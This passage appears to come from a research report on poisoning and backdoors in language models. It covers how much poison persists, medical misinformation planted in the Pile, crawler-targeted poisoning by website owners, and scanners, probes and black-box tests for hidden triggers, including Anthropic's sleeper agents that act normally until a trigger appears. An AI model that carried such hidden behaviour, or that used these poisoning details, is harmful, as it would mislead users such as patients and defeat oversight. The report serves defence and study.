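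| Parameters | After pretraining (points) | After instruction tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Here the larger models kept less of the effect after clean training, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments they kept more. The experiments differed in the planted behaviour, the later training and the range of model sizes, so it is not yet clear whether poison generally persists more in larger models.

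### Medical misinformation

A false belief can surface whenever someone asks about the subject, so it needs no trigger. A team led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, studied this risk in medicine and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 (Alber et al.).

According to TechSpot, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation and inserted it into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. They chose three medical topics, which together appeared in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents, and at first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one topic. The resulting models produced more misinformation on that topic and more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

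The researchers then reduced the amount of poison. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 fake articles. According to TechSpot, at that level of poisoning, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recounts that the poisoned models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. This is a harder case for the validation rule than a backdoor, because the errors affect questions that ordinary patients might ask. In the earlier classification, it comes closest to a subpopulation attack, with some spillover beyond the target. A benchmark can miss the damage if few of its questions concern the poisoned subject, or if its multiple-choice format doesn't bring out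 false claims that the model would make when writing freely. Held-out loss would probably miss it too, because fluent misinformation teaches a model much the same grammar and vocabulary as accurate text.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%, which together imply that about one in five of its alarms was false. Because the filter examines the answer, it can catch an error whether it came from poison or from an honest mistake in the training data. Using this method in other subjects would require a similarly reliable database.

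### Attacks meant to make the whole model worse

None of these experiments was designed to lower a language model's general quality. Graf and colleagues list "degrading model quality" as one aim of an attacker, but their examples are jailbreaks and nonsense in response to certain phrases, which are targeted attacks by this report's definition. In their training runs, they measured only the preference between companies.

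Souly and colleagues' results contain some indirect evidence. In their most heavily poisoned runs, the 500 poisoned documents made up about 0.014% of the training tokens, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. But all the gibberish followed a trigger, so the models could learn to produce it only there. Gibberish scattered through ordinary text might have a different effect.

Attackers are also limited by how much text they can place. The planted comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation averaged 37.5 words. If a typical page has 750 words, an attacker who commented on every available page would control only about 0.0065% of the words in the training set. Lu and colleagues needed 3% poison to lower an image classifier's accuracy by about five points. Language models may respond differently, but an attacker would probably need far more text to ruin one than to plant a backdoor.

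Website owners who object to AI companies collecting their work are better placed because they don't need a comment section. They can fill whole pages with text meant to spoil a model and serve those pages only to the companies' crawlers. The text still has to pass the filters, and fluent but false text would be harder to filter out than random words. It would probably teach the model false claims, as in the medical study, without damaging its command of language.

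Someone inside the company can do more damage with much less effort. The alleged sabotage at ByteDance included tampering with a text model, but it is weak evidence of broad harm to a language model. The claim is disputed, the text model was one component of an image generator, and there is no controlled comparison between damaged and undamaged training.

### Finding a backdoor in a language model

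Methods that reconstruct a trigger in an image model adjust pixels little by little. Text doesn't allow this, because there is nothing halfway between two words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are a million billion possible three-token phrases. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) sum up a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began in 2020. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew, while statistical checks of the weights worked best on small models. Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because an abstract idea or the course of a conversation can serve as a trigger.

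Single-token triggers are easy to find because a tester can try every token in the vocabulary. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes such a search on six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The search could recover single-token triggers whenever the model had learned the backdoor. It also found decoys, tokens that produced the suspicious behaviour although nobody had planted them, and a further test removed most of these. For triggers based on meaning, the search could identify only a broad class, and other members of the class also activated the backdoor.

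Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that narrows the search by using the model's memory. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored ones tend to reproduce the poisoned examples when prompted with the formatting markers of a chat. The scanner works in three steps:

1. Prompt the model in this way many times and collect what it writes.
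2. Pick out phrases that stand out in this text.
3. Test each phrase for signs of a trigger, and rank the candidates.

One sign of a trigger phrase is that the model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Another is that the model's output becomes much more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact wording, because an approximate trigger often works too.

Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors. The company reports a low false-positive rate but gives no figures in its announcement, so the claim is hard to compare with other results. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it requires access to the model's weights.

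It also depends on the poison showing up in text sampled from the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a subtler backdoor, triggered by prompts that express an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

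Customers who can use a model only through a company's service have to check it for backdoors using its answers alone. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) looked for triggers by feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt. Across six models, this found a trigger in 23 of 1,067 rounds (2.16%) and raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models (0.17%). If every round were independent, a tester would need about 105 rounds for a 90% chance of finding a trigger. That many rounds on a clean model would have about a 16% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

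Another approach is to watch a model in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a prompt stating that the year was 2024. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, recognised triggered behaviour with an AUC above 99%, even though its training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) instead compared the meaning of a model's answers with that of normal ones. Tested on a single backdoored model, this method reached 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, so all its errors were backdoored answers that it missed.

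Hu and colleagues recommend checking each of an agent's commands before it runs, for example by requiring human approval for risky ones or confining the agent to an isolated part of the computer. These checks can stop a malicious command whatever triggered it, even if the trigger was an ordinary file path that no input filter could reasonably block. They don't protect against a backdoor whose harm lies in the text itself, such as false medical advice.
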